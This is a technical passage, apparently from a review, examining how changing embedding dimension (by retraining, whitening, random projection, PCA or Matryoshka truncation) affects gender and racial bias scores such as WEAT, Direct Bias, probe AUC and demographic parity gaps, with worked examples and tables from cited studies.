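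Sesari, Hort and Sarro (2022) found a clearer trend in *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, which scored 15 public embeddings made with GloVe, word2vec and fastText on four bias metrics, including WEAT and Direct Bias. They conclude that "small vector lengths lead to a higher bias", where length means the number of dimensions. They also found fastText the least biased in 8 of 12 cases, which fits its low scores in Rai and Awekar's table.

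Sesari and colleagues' conclusion is consistent with the falling word2vec scores, but public embeddings often differ in training text as well as size. Geometry alone would also lower Direct Bias scores in larger embeddings. Only the part of the pattern found with scale-free scores is evidence against this geometric explanation.

### Equal effect sizes, unequal associations

Ignoring scale has a cost, because the effect size gives no idea of how strong an association is. Wolfe and colleagues report the average cosines behind each effect size in their GloVe vectors:

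| Test | X with A | X with B | Y with A | Y with B | Difference in association | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths/arts, male/female terms | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.81 |

The difference in association is about eight times as large for careers as for maths, but the effect size is less than twice as large. If a larger embedding reduced the careers difference from 0.16 to 0.02 and the spread between words by the same proportion, the effect size would still be 1.81. The drop in the difference could nevertheless matter a great deal for a system that combines cosines with other evidence.

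Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the effect size is always 2 or −2 when each set contains a single word, so in that case it contains no information about strength. In one of their examples, the effect size is 2.0 even though *dog* and *cat* differ in association by only 0.001.

Trends in the effect size can therefore mislead. Wolfe and colleagues ran the maths and arts test on embeddings of books from each decade between the 1810s and the 1990s. The effect size rose from 0.07 around 1960 to 1.25 in the 1990s, an apparent return of gender bias, even though neither maths nor arts, tested separately, had a significant association with male or female words in any decade from the 1940s onwards. A rise or fall across embedding dimensions could be just as hard to interpret. Wolfe and colleagues propose reporting the separate associations and the underlying cosines alongside the effect size,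 which would show whether the cosines had shrunk.

The effect size can also disagree with how well the two target sets separate. Schröder and colleagues found this with job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A selection of titles in which the stereotypically male and female jobs were clearly apart had a lower effect size than one in which they slightly overlapped. An invented example shows how this can happen:

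| Associations in X | Associations in Y | Do the sets overlap? | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.9, −0.9 | No | 1.56 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | Yes | 1.61 |

The associations in the first row vary more within each set, which lowers the effect size even though a threshold of zero sorts every word correctly.

Biases can also cancel within each set and leave an effect size of zero, as in the regrouped sets of invented occupations. The effect size is undefined for a perfectly neutral embedding, because every word has the same association and the standard deviation is therefore zero.

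Schröder and colleagues nevertheless call the effect size comparable between models. As with Direct Bias, they mean only that the attribute words do not affect the highest and lowest possible scores, not that typical values are comparable.

A single word's WEAT association does not meet even this weak requirement. Its maximum is the distance between the two attribute averages, which varies from model to model. Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet figure cannot follow their definition, which uses vectors of length 1, because averages of such vectors are never more than 2 apart. They presumably did not scale the vectors first. Even without XLNet, the distances differ more than fivefold, so the same association can be close to the maximum in one model and far from it in another.

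### Whitening the vectors first

The effect size cancels a distortion that affects all associations equally, but anisotropy may affect some words more than others. Ono and colleagues tried to correct for this by whitening the vectors before running WEAT. They used a version called ZCA, which changes the vectors as little as possible while making them vary equally in every direction:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

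Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. Ono and colleagues estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 words or sentences from Wikipedia.

They ran all ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 were significant before whitening but not after, and 10 became significant. More than 30% therefore changed status. Some effect sizes rose and others fell, as these examples show:

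| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News word2vec | Male/female names, career/family | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Google News word2vec | Maths/arts, male/female terms | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| GloVe | European-American/African-American names (largest set), pleasant/unpleasant | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| BERT | Science/arts, male/female terms | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 | Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
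| SimCSE-RoBERTa | Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.47 | 0.15 |

Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from tests of racial bias. Ono and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that different word sets may line up differently with the directions in which the vectors vary most.

A small shift in effect size can change whether a result is significant. One of the 12 changes in significance was in a test of racial bias in SimCSE-BERT, where the effect size only went from 0.50 to 0.32. But many shifts were much larger, and in 29 of the 70 cases, either the significance changed or the effect size moved by more than 0.5.

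Whitening is invertible, so it removes no information, yet it reduced the maths and arts effect size in the Google News vectors by 0.88. Rai and Awekar's figures imply a similar fall of 0.9 on the same test as dimension rises from 20 to 1,000. A fall of that size can therefore come from a change in how the vectors are spread, without any loss of information about gender.

It is less clear which score is better. Ono and colleagues checked how well cosines match human ratings of word similarity. On a standard set of word pairs, the rank correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.263 to 0.620 after whitening, so its original cosines were evidently poor measures of meaning. For the Google News vectors, however, one correlation fell from 0.686 to 0.661 and another rose from 0.441 to 0.469. These mixed changes give little reason to prefer the whitened score of 0.09 for maths and arts to the original 0.97.

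Whitening can apparently hide an association as well as reveal one. People reliably associate instruments with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness, and most of the other models show the same association after whitening, but in SimCSE-RoBERTa whitening nearly erased it. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a different reference text might give different results, and they recommend reporting the scores from before and after whitening together.

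They did not compare several sizes of the same model, so their results do not show whether whitening would remove the drops in the word2vec scores. Larger embeddings may be more or less evenly spread than smaller ones, and Rai and Awekar used the vectors as trained, without whitening them.

### Effect sizes in two current embedding models

Large effect sizes still occur in recent models with many dimensions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) applied WEAT to Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, which turn whole texts into vectors. It compared 20 job advertisements in competitive, assertive language with 20 that emphasise cooperation and support. The attribute words were the eight male and eight female terms from the original WEAT study, such as *he*, *she*, *son* and *daughter*.

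In both models, the assertive advertisements were more strongly associated with the male words. Effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45 across vectors of the job titles alone and of the full descriptions. A random grouping of 40 texts would typically give an effect size of about 0.3. Permutation tests, which repeatedly regroup the texts at random, gave p-values of 0.0015 or less.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, however, built the contrast into their advertisements. They had a language model write drafts around words that earlier research had classed as masculine or feminine, then edited the drafts by hand. The job titles include *Senior Sales Strategist* on one side and *Patient Care Coordinator* on the other. Ordinary advertisements would probably differ less. They also tested how language models rate candidates, but used different models from those in the WEAT tests, so they regard the WEAT results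 as only indirect evidence about those ratings.

The effect sizes could also come from small underlying cosines. In a 768-dimensional embedding with evenly spread vectors, lasting cosines of ±0.02 would produce an expected effect size of about 1, and cosines of ±0.04 would produce about 1.5.

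## Changing the dimension of a finished embedding

Retraining an embedding at a new size changes its contents as well as its dimension. Rai and Awekar's largest word2vec model, for example, could have scored lower simply because it trained badly. Shrinking one finished embedding avoids this problem. Mirzaev and colleagues proposed projecting large embeddings with low bias scores into fewer dimensions to see whether they "regain their measurable bias". If cosine similarity had merely hidden the bias, the score should rise again.

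However, a projection can raise Direct Bias even when there was no bias to recover. The meaning of a higher score depends on the kind of projection, which Mirzaev and colleagues did not specify.

### Random projection

The simplest method multiplies each vector by a matrix of random numbers. To get q dimensions, the matrix needs q rows, with entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/q. *Node Similarities under Random Projections* shows that if two vectors had a cosine of r, their new cosine is approximately normally distributed around r, with variance (1 − r²)²/q.

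Suppose a word has a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction in a 300-dimensional embedding, and q is 50. The variance is 0.0197, so the standard deviation is 0.14. Over many random projections, the signed cosine still averages 0.08, but a single projection can give anything from about −0.34 to 0.50. Direct Bias uses the absolute cosine, which rises to 0.13 on average. For a word at right angles to the gender direction, it rises from 0 to 0.11.

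| Dimensions after projection | Mean absolute cosine, original cosine 0.08 | Mean absolute cosine, original cosine 0 | Chance that 0.08 changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original vectors) | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.084 | 0.046 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.089 | 0.056 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.080 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 29% |
| 25 | 0.171 | 0.160 | 35% |

The 300-dimension row differs from the original embedding, which also had 300 dimensions, because multiplying by a matrix of independent random numbers distorts the vectors even when it keeps the number of dimensions the same. Projecting onto randomly chosen perpendicular axes would avoid this distortion at 300 dimensions, since it would only rotate the embedding. But at 50 dimensions the standard deviation would still be about 0.13, so most of the increase in Direct Bias would remain.

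The last column uses another result from the paper, which gives the chance that a projection reverses which of two items has the larger dot product with a third. For *he*, *she* and a third word, this chance depends only on q and the third word's cosine with *he* − *she*. At 50 dimensions, more than a quarter of projections would reverse whether *he* or *she* has the larger dot product with a word whose cosine is 0.08.

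So the projected embedding looks more biased, although it separates the gendered word from the neutral one less well. The two words' absolute cosines differ by 0.08 in the original embedding and by less than 0.02 at 50 dimensions. The projection lowers the WEAT effect size, however, because it makes the cosines within each set of words vary more. If one set has cosines of 0.08 with the attribute direction and the other has −0.08, the effect size falls from 2 to about 1.

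Keeping the sign of each word's score removes the false increase. One would project the embedding many times and average the signed scores for each word separately, because averaging across words would let male and female associations cancel. With 100 projections to 50 dimensions, a word's average would typically be within 0.014 of its cosine in the original embedding. But one could have measured that cosine directly.

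Even if cosine geometry had hidden the bias, a random projection would not restore the signed score. In the earlier example with *engineer*, the cosine fell from 0.2 to 0.1 only because the vector became longer. On average, a random projection shrinks the gender component and the rest of the vector by the same proportion, so the signed cosine stays around 0.1.

One can also compute scores along random directions before and after the projection, as suggested earlier for uneven embeddings. If Direct Bias rises no more than those scores do, the projection has recovered nothing specific to gender. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) made a similar comparison of male–female word pairs with random word pairs and random unit vectors. One gender direction stood out, while the other directions among the gendered pairs looked much like random ones.

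### Projection onto the main principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA), the method used to find the gender direction, can also reduce the dimension of a whole embedding by keeping only the directions along which the vectors vary most. Unlike a random projection, PCA treats directions unequally, so the result depends on how much of the gender direction lies within those it keeps.

If the gender direction g lies entirely within the retained directions, each word keeps its component along g but loses part of its length. Let P be the projection and e the share of the word's squared length that it retains. The new cosine is

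$$\cos(Pw,g)=\frac{\cos(w,g)}{\sqrt{e}}$$

The larger version of *engineer* has a squared length of 100. If PCA discards directions that account for 75 of that 100, the squared length drops to 25 and the cosine rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The projection undoes the effect of the extra length, which is the result Mirzaev and colleagues had in mind.

If g lies entirely within the discarded directions, the words lose their components along it. Direct Bias might not reveal this, because recomputing the gender direction from the projected pairs would scale up differences close to zero, which are mostly noise, and at 50 dimensions the score could be around 0.11 again. Reporting how much of the original gender direction survives would expose the problem. In practice, g will usually lie partly in the retained directions and partly in the discarded ones. The cosine can then rise, fall or change sign, because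 the retained and discarded parts of the dot product may have opposite signs.

Even a genuine recovery could mean either that the larger embedding's bias was hidden or that the larger embedding was less biased. In Karkada and colleagues' simplified model of skip-gram, a small embedding is a truncated copy of a large one, so keeping the 50 strongest directions of a 300-dimensional embedding would reproduce the 50-dimensional embedding and its bias score. In the earlier *nurse* example, the association weakened from −1.0 at 50 dimensions to −0.4 at 300, and projecting the larger embedding back to 50 dimensions restores −1.0. The larger embedding really was less biased in this example, but the logic of the 2019 proposal would imply that its bias was only hidden.

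Comparing dot products as well as cosines would help distinguish the two cases. The component of *engineer* along the gender direction is 1 before and after the projection, so only the vector's length has changed. For *nurse*, the dot product with *he* − *she* changes from −0.4 to −1.0.

PCA also normally begins by subtracting the average vector, and this alone can raise the score. In the BERT vectors that Ono and colleagues measured, the common component makes up about 82% of the squared length. If the gender direction is at right angles to this component, subtracting that component multiplies a typical cosine with the gender direction by about 2.4 before PCA discards any dimensions. The fair comparison is therefore between the projected vectors and the centred full-size vectors.

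The retained share e also differs between words, so PCA can change how they rank by cosine with the gender direction. Suppose two words both have a cosine of 0.1 with a retained gender direction, and PCA keeps 64% of the first word's squared length and 25% of the second's. Their new cosines are 0.125 and 0.2. The second word now looks more gendered only because PCA removed more of the rest of its vector.

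Such differences can be large in real embeddings. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) reduced two 200-dimensional word2vec embeddings of fairy tales to 32 dimensions. On average, words kept 26% of their ten nearest neighbours in one embedding and 28% in the other, with a standard deviation across words of about 20 percentage points. In the first embedding, the share of its squared length that a word's vector retained was the best predictor of how many neighbours the word kept. The researchers did not measure gender associations, but reporting only the average score in a bias study could hide such changes.

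Changing the dimension may also affect some bias scores more than others. According to *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026), Direct Bias is concentrated in the first principal component of the gendered pairs, and removing that component eliminates most of it but leaves some of the broader associations between words. A PCA projection that discards the gender direction might therefore bring Direct Bias close to zero and still leave stereotyped words near one another. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) identifies five entries of BERT's vectors that each predict gender fairly well alone, so dropping some entries may not remove the gender information.

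### Matryoshka prefixes

Some embedding models let users change the dimension without fitting a projection. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) introduced a training method that makes the first m entries of a vector, called a prefix, usable on their own. The method calculates the model's error from the full vector, as ordinary training does, but also from several prefixes, and adds up the results. For a vector of 2,048 entries, the prefixes might have 1,024, 512 and so on down to 8. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was trained this way, according to *SMEC* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

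To shorten a vector h, one keeps its first m entries and divides them by their length, as *X-Embedding* (2026) does for a model that searches patents:

$$z_m=\frac{h_{1:m}}{\|h_{1:m}\|}$$

Dividing a truncated embedding by its length restores the length to 1, and this affects bias scores. Suppose a text has the vector (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, and the gender direction is (1, 0, 0, 0). The cosine is 0.1. Truncating the vector to its first two entries, (0.1, 0.7), reduces its length to 0.71. Dividing by that length gives (0.14, 0.99), and the cosine becomes 0.14. Software that skips the division and uses the dot product as if it were a cosine would still return 0.1. A gender direction spread over all four entries would also need to be truncated and divided by its new length.

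*MIC* (2026) points out that truncation is a projection onto the first m axes. Cosines therefore behave much as they do under PCA, and they rise if truncation keeps the gender direction but removes other content.

A bias test across prefixes would change only the number of entries, not the model, training text or training run, so random differences between training runs could not explain a trend. But the random baseline would change. For evenly spread vectors, it rises from 0.014 at 3,072 dimensions to 0.050 at 256, so truncation could more than triple the Direct Bias of even a set of neutral texts.

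Such a test would also mix the effect of having fewer entries with the effect of choosing the first ones. Matryoshka training encourages a model to put important information early, though *SpecMRL* (2026) notes that the method does not guarantee this order. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026), which studies whether embeddings capture hierarchies of concepts, separates the two effects by comparing prefixes with equally long selections of shuffled entries and of the last entries. The prefixes did better than the shuffled selections in most conditions.

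The same controls would work for bias. If Direct Bias rose equally for prefixes and for random selections of entries, the number of entries alone could explain the change. If it rose more for prefixes, gender might be concentrated in the early entries, or variance might be spread less evenly in prefixes than in random selections. *MIC* points out that Matryoshka training does not control how variance is distributed within a prefix, so the theoretical baseline may be wrong. Scores along random directions would therefore be needed as well.

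Prefixes and PCA also affect embeddings differently, so a bias result for one might not hold for the other. When Loganathan and colleagues reduced the sentence vectors of Nomic v1.5, a Matryoshka-trained model, from 768 to 128 dimensions, sentences kept 60% of their ten nearest neighbours with prefixes and 49% with PCA.

### Group differences in reduced face data

The most direct measurements of group information in reduced embeddings come from face recognition. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) reduced 512-dimensional face embeddings with PCA, without using gender labels. They trained four types of classifier to predict gender and reported the best result on people outside the training data. They also measured how often the system matched two images of the same person, at a threshold that wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

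| Dimensions | Accuracy of gender prediction | Same-person pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (original) | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| 128 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| 22 | 58.4% | 82.3% |

Discarding three quarters of the dimensions barely changed the prediction accuracy, but at 22 dimensions most of the information about gender was gone (guessing gender would give 50% accuracy). Keeping randomly chosen entries instead of principal components changed the accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, so the number of dimensions mattered more than which ones were kept.

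In these results, a higher score after projection does not mean more recoverable bias. For evenly spread vectors, the average absolute cosine between unrelated faces would rise from 0.035 at 512 dimensions to 0.17 at 22. Öztürk and colleagues observed that cosines spread out in the same way in vectors reduced by their own method. A score based on absolute cosines could therefore rise even as a classifier recovers less information about gender.

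A single gender direction would also miss much of the gender information in these embeddings. On vectors with nothing removed, a linear classifier predicted gender with 65.1% accuracy and a neural network with 95.8%, so much of the information does not lie along a single direction. Word embeddings may well respond differently to reduction, because a face belongs to a person with a recorded gender, whereas the word *nurse* is only associated with one.

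Reducing the dimension can also harm one group more than another. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, applied PCA to photographs of faces, each with 1,764 pixels. They measured reconstruction error, the squared distance between an original image and the approximation that PCA makes from the retained directions. Women's faces had a higher average error than men's, and at 20 dimensions the gap was as much as 10% of the total error. The gap remained when they sampled equal numbers of men and women, so the smaller number of women in the collection was not the only cause. PCA minimises the total error without requiring it to be divided evenly between groups.

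Samadi and colleagues proposed an alternative called Fair PCA. For each of two groups, it measures how much the error under the shared projection exceeds the lowest error possible with a separate projection for that group. It then chooses the shared projection that minimises the larger excess, which makes the two excesses equal. Their algorithm needs at most one extra dimension to match the best fair result. On the face data, it reduced the excess error for women and increased it for men.

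PCA causes this group difference, which is real and doesn't depend on how cosines behave in high dimensions. But the difference is in how accurately the reduced data represent each group, which is separate from whether an embedding associates women with nursing. The two could be connected. If PCA kept the gender direction but removed more detail from words associated with women than from words associated with men, the cosines of the words associated with women would rise more. This is only a possibility, because Samadi and colleagues did not study word embeddings.

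Their method also requires group labels, which collections of text often lack. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (KM and Jain, 2026) describes a way to find, without labels, the division of a dataset into two groups that PCA treats most unequally. In data on university students, the group that PCA disadvantaged differed from the other mainly in features of their institutions and courses that can indicate social disadvantage, and to a lesser extent in gender.

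### The missing test on text embeddings

*Evaluating Unsupervised Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Pretrained Sentence Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2024) tested PCA, random projection and three other methods on vectors from six sentence-embedding models. PCA could remove about half of the dimensions while reducing performance by no more than 1% on tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had evaluated how dimension reduction affects social bias, and they called for such tests before these methods came into wide use.

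That gap still appears to be open, because later evaluations have focused on how well the shortened vectors perform. Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, tested Matryoshka prefixes on 38 tasks. Above 16 dimensions, halving the size once made no statistically detectable difference to performance, but halving it twice always did. Performance fell much more on search than on other tasks. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) likewise reports that classification tolerates heavy compression and that search generally degrades most. If bias in search results changes with truncation, a test that uses only classification could miss it.

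No published study appears to have measured social bias in the same text embedding before and after reducing its dimension, whether by random projection, PCA or truncation. The closest evidence comes from Ono and colleagues, who whitened finished embeddings without shortening them. In GloVe, the effect sizes on the three gender tests changed little, from 1.72 to 1.63 for careers and family, from 1.28 to 1.27 for maths and arts, and from 1.09 to 0.94 for science and arts. In the Google News vectors, the score for science and arts fell from 1.14 to 0.59. A projection that also changes how evenly the vectors are spread could likewise affect bias scores differently in different embeddings, even at the same dimension.

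## Whether group information and unequal decisions persist

A classifier trained on whole vectors can use gender information anywhere in them, not just along the gender direction. Classifiers, and the decisions people make with them, can therefore provide evidence that does not depend on cosines.

### Stereotypes that survive a near-zero score

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two embeddings that other researchers had designed to be free of gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the first by deleting the gender component of neutral words in the Google News vectors. The second, GN-GloVe, is a version of GloVe trained to push gender information into the last entry of each vector, so that users can drop that entry. Both methods greatly reduce the projection onto the gender direction.

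Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother*. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning of the remaining words, as scored in the ordinary embedding, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words to predict each word's original leaning, and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy in both tests.

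| Embedding | Clustering, ordinary version | Clustering, debiased | Classifier, ordinary version | Classifier, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After debiasing, *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Deleting one direction out of 300 hardly changes the similarity of most word pairs, so words that share a stereotype stay close together. Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours. In the Google News vectors, debiasing lowered the correlation between this count and the profession's original bias score only from 0.747 to 0.606. The correlation was 0.820 in ordinary GloVe and 0.792 in GN-GloVe.

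These accuracies apply to the most strongly gendered words, and ordinary vocabulary would be harder to sort. The classifier could also draw curved boundaries, so a linear probe might do worse. Words at opposite ends of almost any direction probably differ in topic, so a classifier might recover other deleted directions just as well. Gonen and Goldberg did not test this, so their results show that gender information survives the deletion, but not that it is harder to remove than other information.

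In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi deleted the principal components of the gendered pairs one at a time from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. Deleting the first took Direct Bias almost to zero in all three, as expected from how the gender direction is defined. But the WEAT association fell more slowly, sometimes rose again as they deleted more components, and behaved differently in each embedding.

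The first component accounts for only about 48% of the variance in the differences between male and female words, and the first ten account for 93%. Male and female words therefore still differ in other directions after the first component is deleted, and a word like *nurse* can still be more similar to one group. But the researchers plotted WEAT on a normalised scale, so it is hard to judge how strong the remaining associations are.

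Both studies lowered the score by deleting a direction. If the geometric explanation is right, adding dimensions instead leaves each word's gender component in place, so a classifier should find gender more easily than in a debiased embedding.

A larger embedding with a low projection score may still contain gender information. But the deletion experiments cannot show that larger embeddings keep their stereotypes, because retraining at a larger size could weaken the link between *nurse* and *receptionist*, which deleting the gender direction does not do.

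### Recovering gender from text embeddings

Current text embeddings can reveal a writer's or applicant's gender almost perfectly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They embedded the résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts separately with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and kept the first 250 entries of each vector. With some structured data added, this gave about 1,000 numbers per applicant. A linear model used these numbers to predict the gender of applicants outside its training data, with an AUC of 99.6%.

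AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Suppose two men score 0.9 and 0.4, and two women score 0.6 and 0.2. The man scores higher in three of the four man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so unlike Direct Bias, it does not fall just because all the numbers shrink.

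The applications contained names and pronouns, so the 99.6% doesn't measure stereotyping. When Isley and colleagues replaced these and other explicit signs of gender with neutral wording, the AUC fell to 81.3%. That figure is more relevant to implicit associations, since the model had to rely on subtler patterns in the text. Some of those patterns may reflect real differences between the applicants, such as their choice of degree subject. The AUC was 61.7% with a third set of inputs, mainly 396 criteria that admissions officers consider relevant.

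The study used only one size of vector, so it cannot show whether added dimensions make gender easier or harder to recover. Even a comparison of several sizes would need care, because a probe can improve simply by having more entries to combine. Suppose men and women differ by 0.1 standard deviations on average in every entry, and the entries vary independently within each group. The best linear probe adds them up. The difference between the groups' average totals grows in proportion to d, but the noise grows only as √d, which gives

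$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Dimension | Difference between groups in each entry | AUC of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 standard deviations | 64% |
| 100 | 0.1 standard deviations | 76% |
| 400 | 0.1 standard deviations | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 standard deviations | 99% |

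The larger vectors contain more information about gender in total, but no single entry has become more gendered. A rising AUC therefore doesn't show that any particular stereotype has strengthened. As Öztürk and colleagues discarded entries from face embeddings, gender became harder to predict, which fits this pattern. Added dimensions that contain no information about gender can also make a probe less accurate on new people, because it has more weights to estimate from the same number of examples.

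### How encoded gender affects admissions

Isley and colleagues also showed how gender information in an embedding can affect decisions. They treated the admissions officers' actual scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct. To create biased versions, they raised men's scores by b points on average and lowered women's by the same amount, then trained models on the results. They measured the resulting bias by comparing the models' predictions for a male and a female version of each application.

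For a model that predicts the biased scores as well as the embedding allows, the difference between the two versions is

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias without tampering}+2b\,(p_m-p_f)$$

Here p_m and p_f are the average probabilities, estimated from the embedding, that the male and female versions belong to a man. If the embedding contained no information about gender, p_m and p_f would be equal and the model would not learn the added bias. With text-embedding-3-large the difference was 0.91, so at b = 2.5 the added bias was about 4.6 points. When the researchers selected the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, almost none were women.

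They repeated the analysis with another embedding model, mxbai-embed-large-v1. Its AUC for gender was nearly as high, at 98.2%, but the difference in probabilities was only 0.67, which gives an added bias of about 3.4 points. Two embeddings with similar AUCs near the maximum can therefore pass on different amounts of bias to decisions.

The bias in this experiment was artificial. Isley and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the real scores after adjusting for the admissions criteria. The experiment shows what a model would do if past decisions had been biased. It also involves training a model on those decisions, a step that is absent from a system that only ranks texts by cosine.

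### Predictions from narrower and wider embeddings

A more direct test changes the embedding size and measures the decisions. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) did this in *FAIRSPLIT* with the Adult dataset, which contains census-type records of 45,222 people. A neural network turns each record into an embedding, and a final layer uses it to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained networks without fairness correction at five embedding sizes, with five runs at each size.

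They measured the demographic parity gap, which here is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to be high earners. The model predicts that someone is a high earner when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. They also averaged this gap over all possible thresholds, so that the result doesn't depend on any one threshold. Both measures are in percentage points.

| Embedding dimension | Demographic parity gap | Threshold-free gap |
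|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| 64 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 256 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| 512 | 17.5 | 18.5 |

At 512 dimensions, the gap had fallen by only 2.3 points. If it had shrunk in proportion to 1/√d, as cosines between random vectors do, it would have fallen to about 5 points. Shkabrii and colleagues conclude that embedding size does not by itself make predictions fairer.

The small decline is probably not chance, since the gap fell at every step and varied by less than a point between runs of the same size. But the threshold-free gap hardly changed, so the estimated probabilities for men and women remained about as far apart as before. The decline may therefore come mainly from people whose probabilities are close to 0.5. For example, if a small model predicts high earnings for 30% of men and 10% of women, and a larger one makes an eighth fewer such predictions for each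 group, the gap shrinks from 20 to 17.5 points, but men are still three times as likely as women to get the prediction. The researchers do not report the separate shares for men and women needed to confirm this.

Part of the gap comes from the data. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the dataset earn more than $50,000, a difference of 19.8 points, so even a model that made no mistakes would have that gap. Changing the embedding's size does not change this difference, and training for accuracy rewards the model for reproducing it.

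The largest embedding, with 512 dimensions, may also be a weaker test than its size suggests. All its entries are calculated from the 256 values in the previous layer, so they cannot contain any information that those values lack. For information about gender, the experiment effectively compares 32 with 256 dimensions, and the gap fell by 1.6 points over that range.

Shkabrii and colleagues also compared five image models. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models predicted whether a face was labeled "attractive", and the gap is the difference between women and men. On UTKFace, the models predicted a person's age group, and the gap is the largest difference between any two of three racial groups.

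| Image model | Embedding dimension | CelebA gap | UTKFace gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 52.8 | 27.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 53.2 | 28.9 |
| MobileNetV4-S | 960 | 51.6 | 28.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 1,280 | 50.6 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 52.4 | 27.9 |

Neither column shows a clear trend with embedding size. The models also differ in design and number of layers, which could hide an effect of dimension. But ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have embeddings of the same size, and their CelebA gaps differ by 0.4 points. The gaps of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ by the same amount, although ResNet-50's embedding is four times larger. On CelebA, every model's gap exceeded the 40-point difference in the labels, so the models exaggerated that difference at every embedding size.

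The Adult and image results are only indirect evidence about word associations. Networks learn these embeddings from labelled examples of the task, whereas skip-gram learns from the contexts of words. An income record has no equivalent of the link between *nurse* and *she*. The network's final layer also learns its own weights, so it can compensate if the gender component becomes a smaller part of a longer vector. A search engine that ranks pages by cosine cannot do this, so the results are most relevant to systems that train a classifier on an embedding.

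### Information about gender without unequal predictions

Finding gender in an embedding does not prove that decisions based on it are unequal. Shkabrii and colleagues mainly set out to test a method that reduces the gap. The method divides the embedding's entries into two groups during training, pushes gender information into one group and makes predictions only from the other.

On CelebA, this reduced the gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. But a linear probe could predict gender from the entries used for the predictions with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% from the ordinary model's whole embedding. Both figures are averages of the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men. On the Adult data, the gap fell from 19.4 points to 1.0 while a nonlinear probe's accuracy hardly changed (79.1% to 78.5%), so a classifier can have access to gender information and make little use of it.

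The method usually leaves fewer entries for prediction, and on CelebA the versions with fewer entries generally had smaller gaps. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that a version of the gap has an upper limit, which rises with the square root of the number of entries used. That limit also depends on how closely the entries are related to gender, and the method changes both this relationship and the number of entries, so these results don't establish that larger embeddings are less fair. In the Adult experiment, where only the embedding's size changed, the ordinary model's gap fell slightly as the number of entries rose.

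Reducing the gap in predictions also lowered average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks true cases above false ones, from 84.5% to 80.4% on CelebA. Some loss is unavoidable when the label is more common in one group than the other. The error rates for men and women must add up to at least the gap in the labels minus the gap in the predictions, which on CelebA is 40.0 − 18.3, or about 22 points. The same limit would apply if adding dimensions to an embedding lowered the gap this much, so a large fall in the gap with no loss of accuracy would be implausible on such data.

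### Do embedding scores predict unfair applications?

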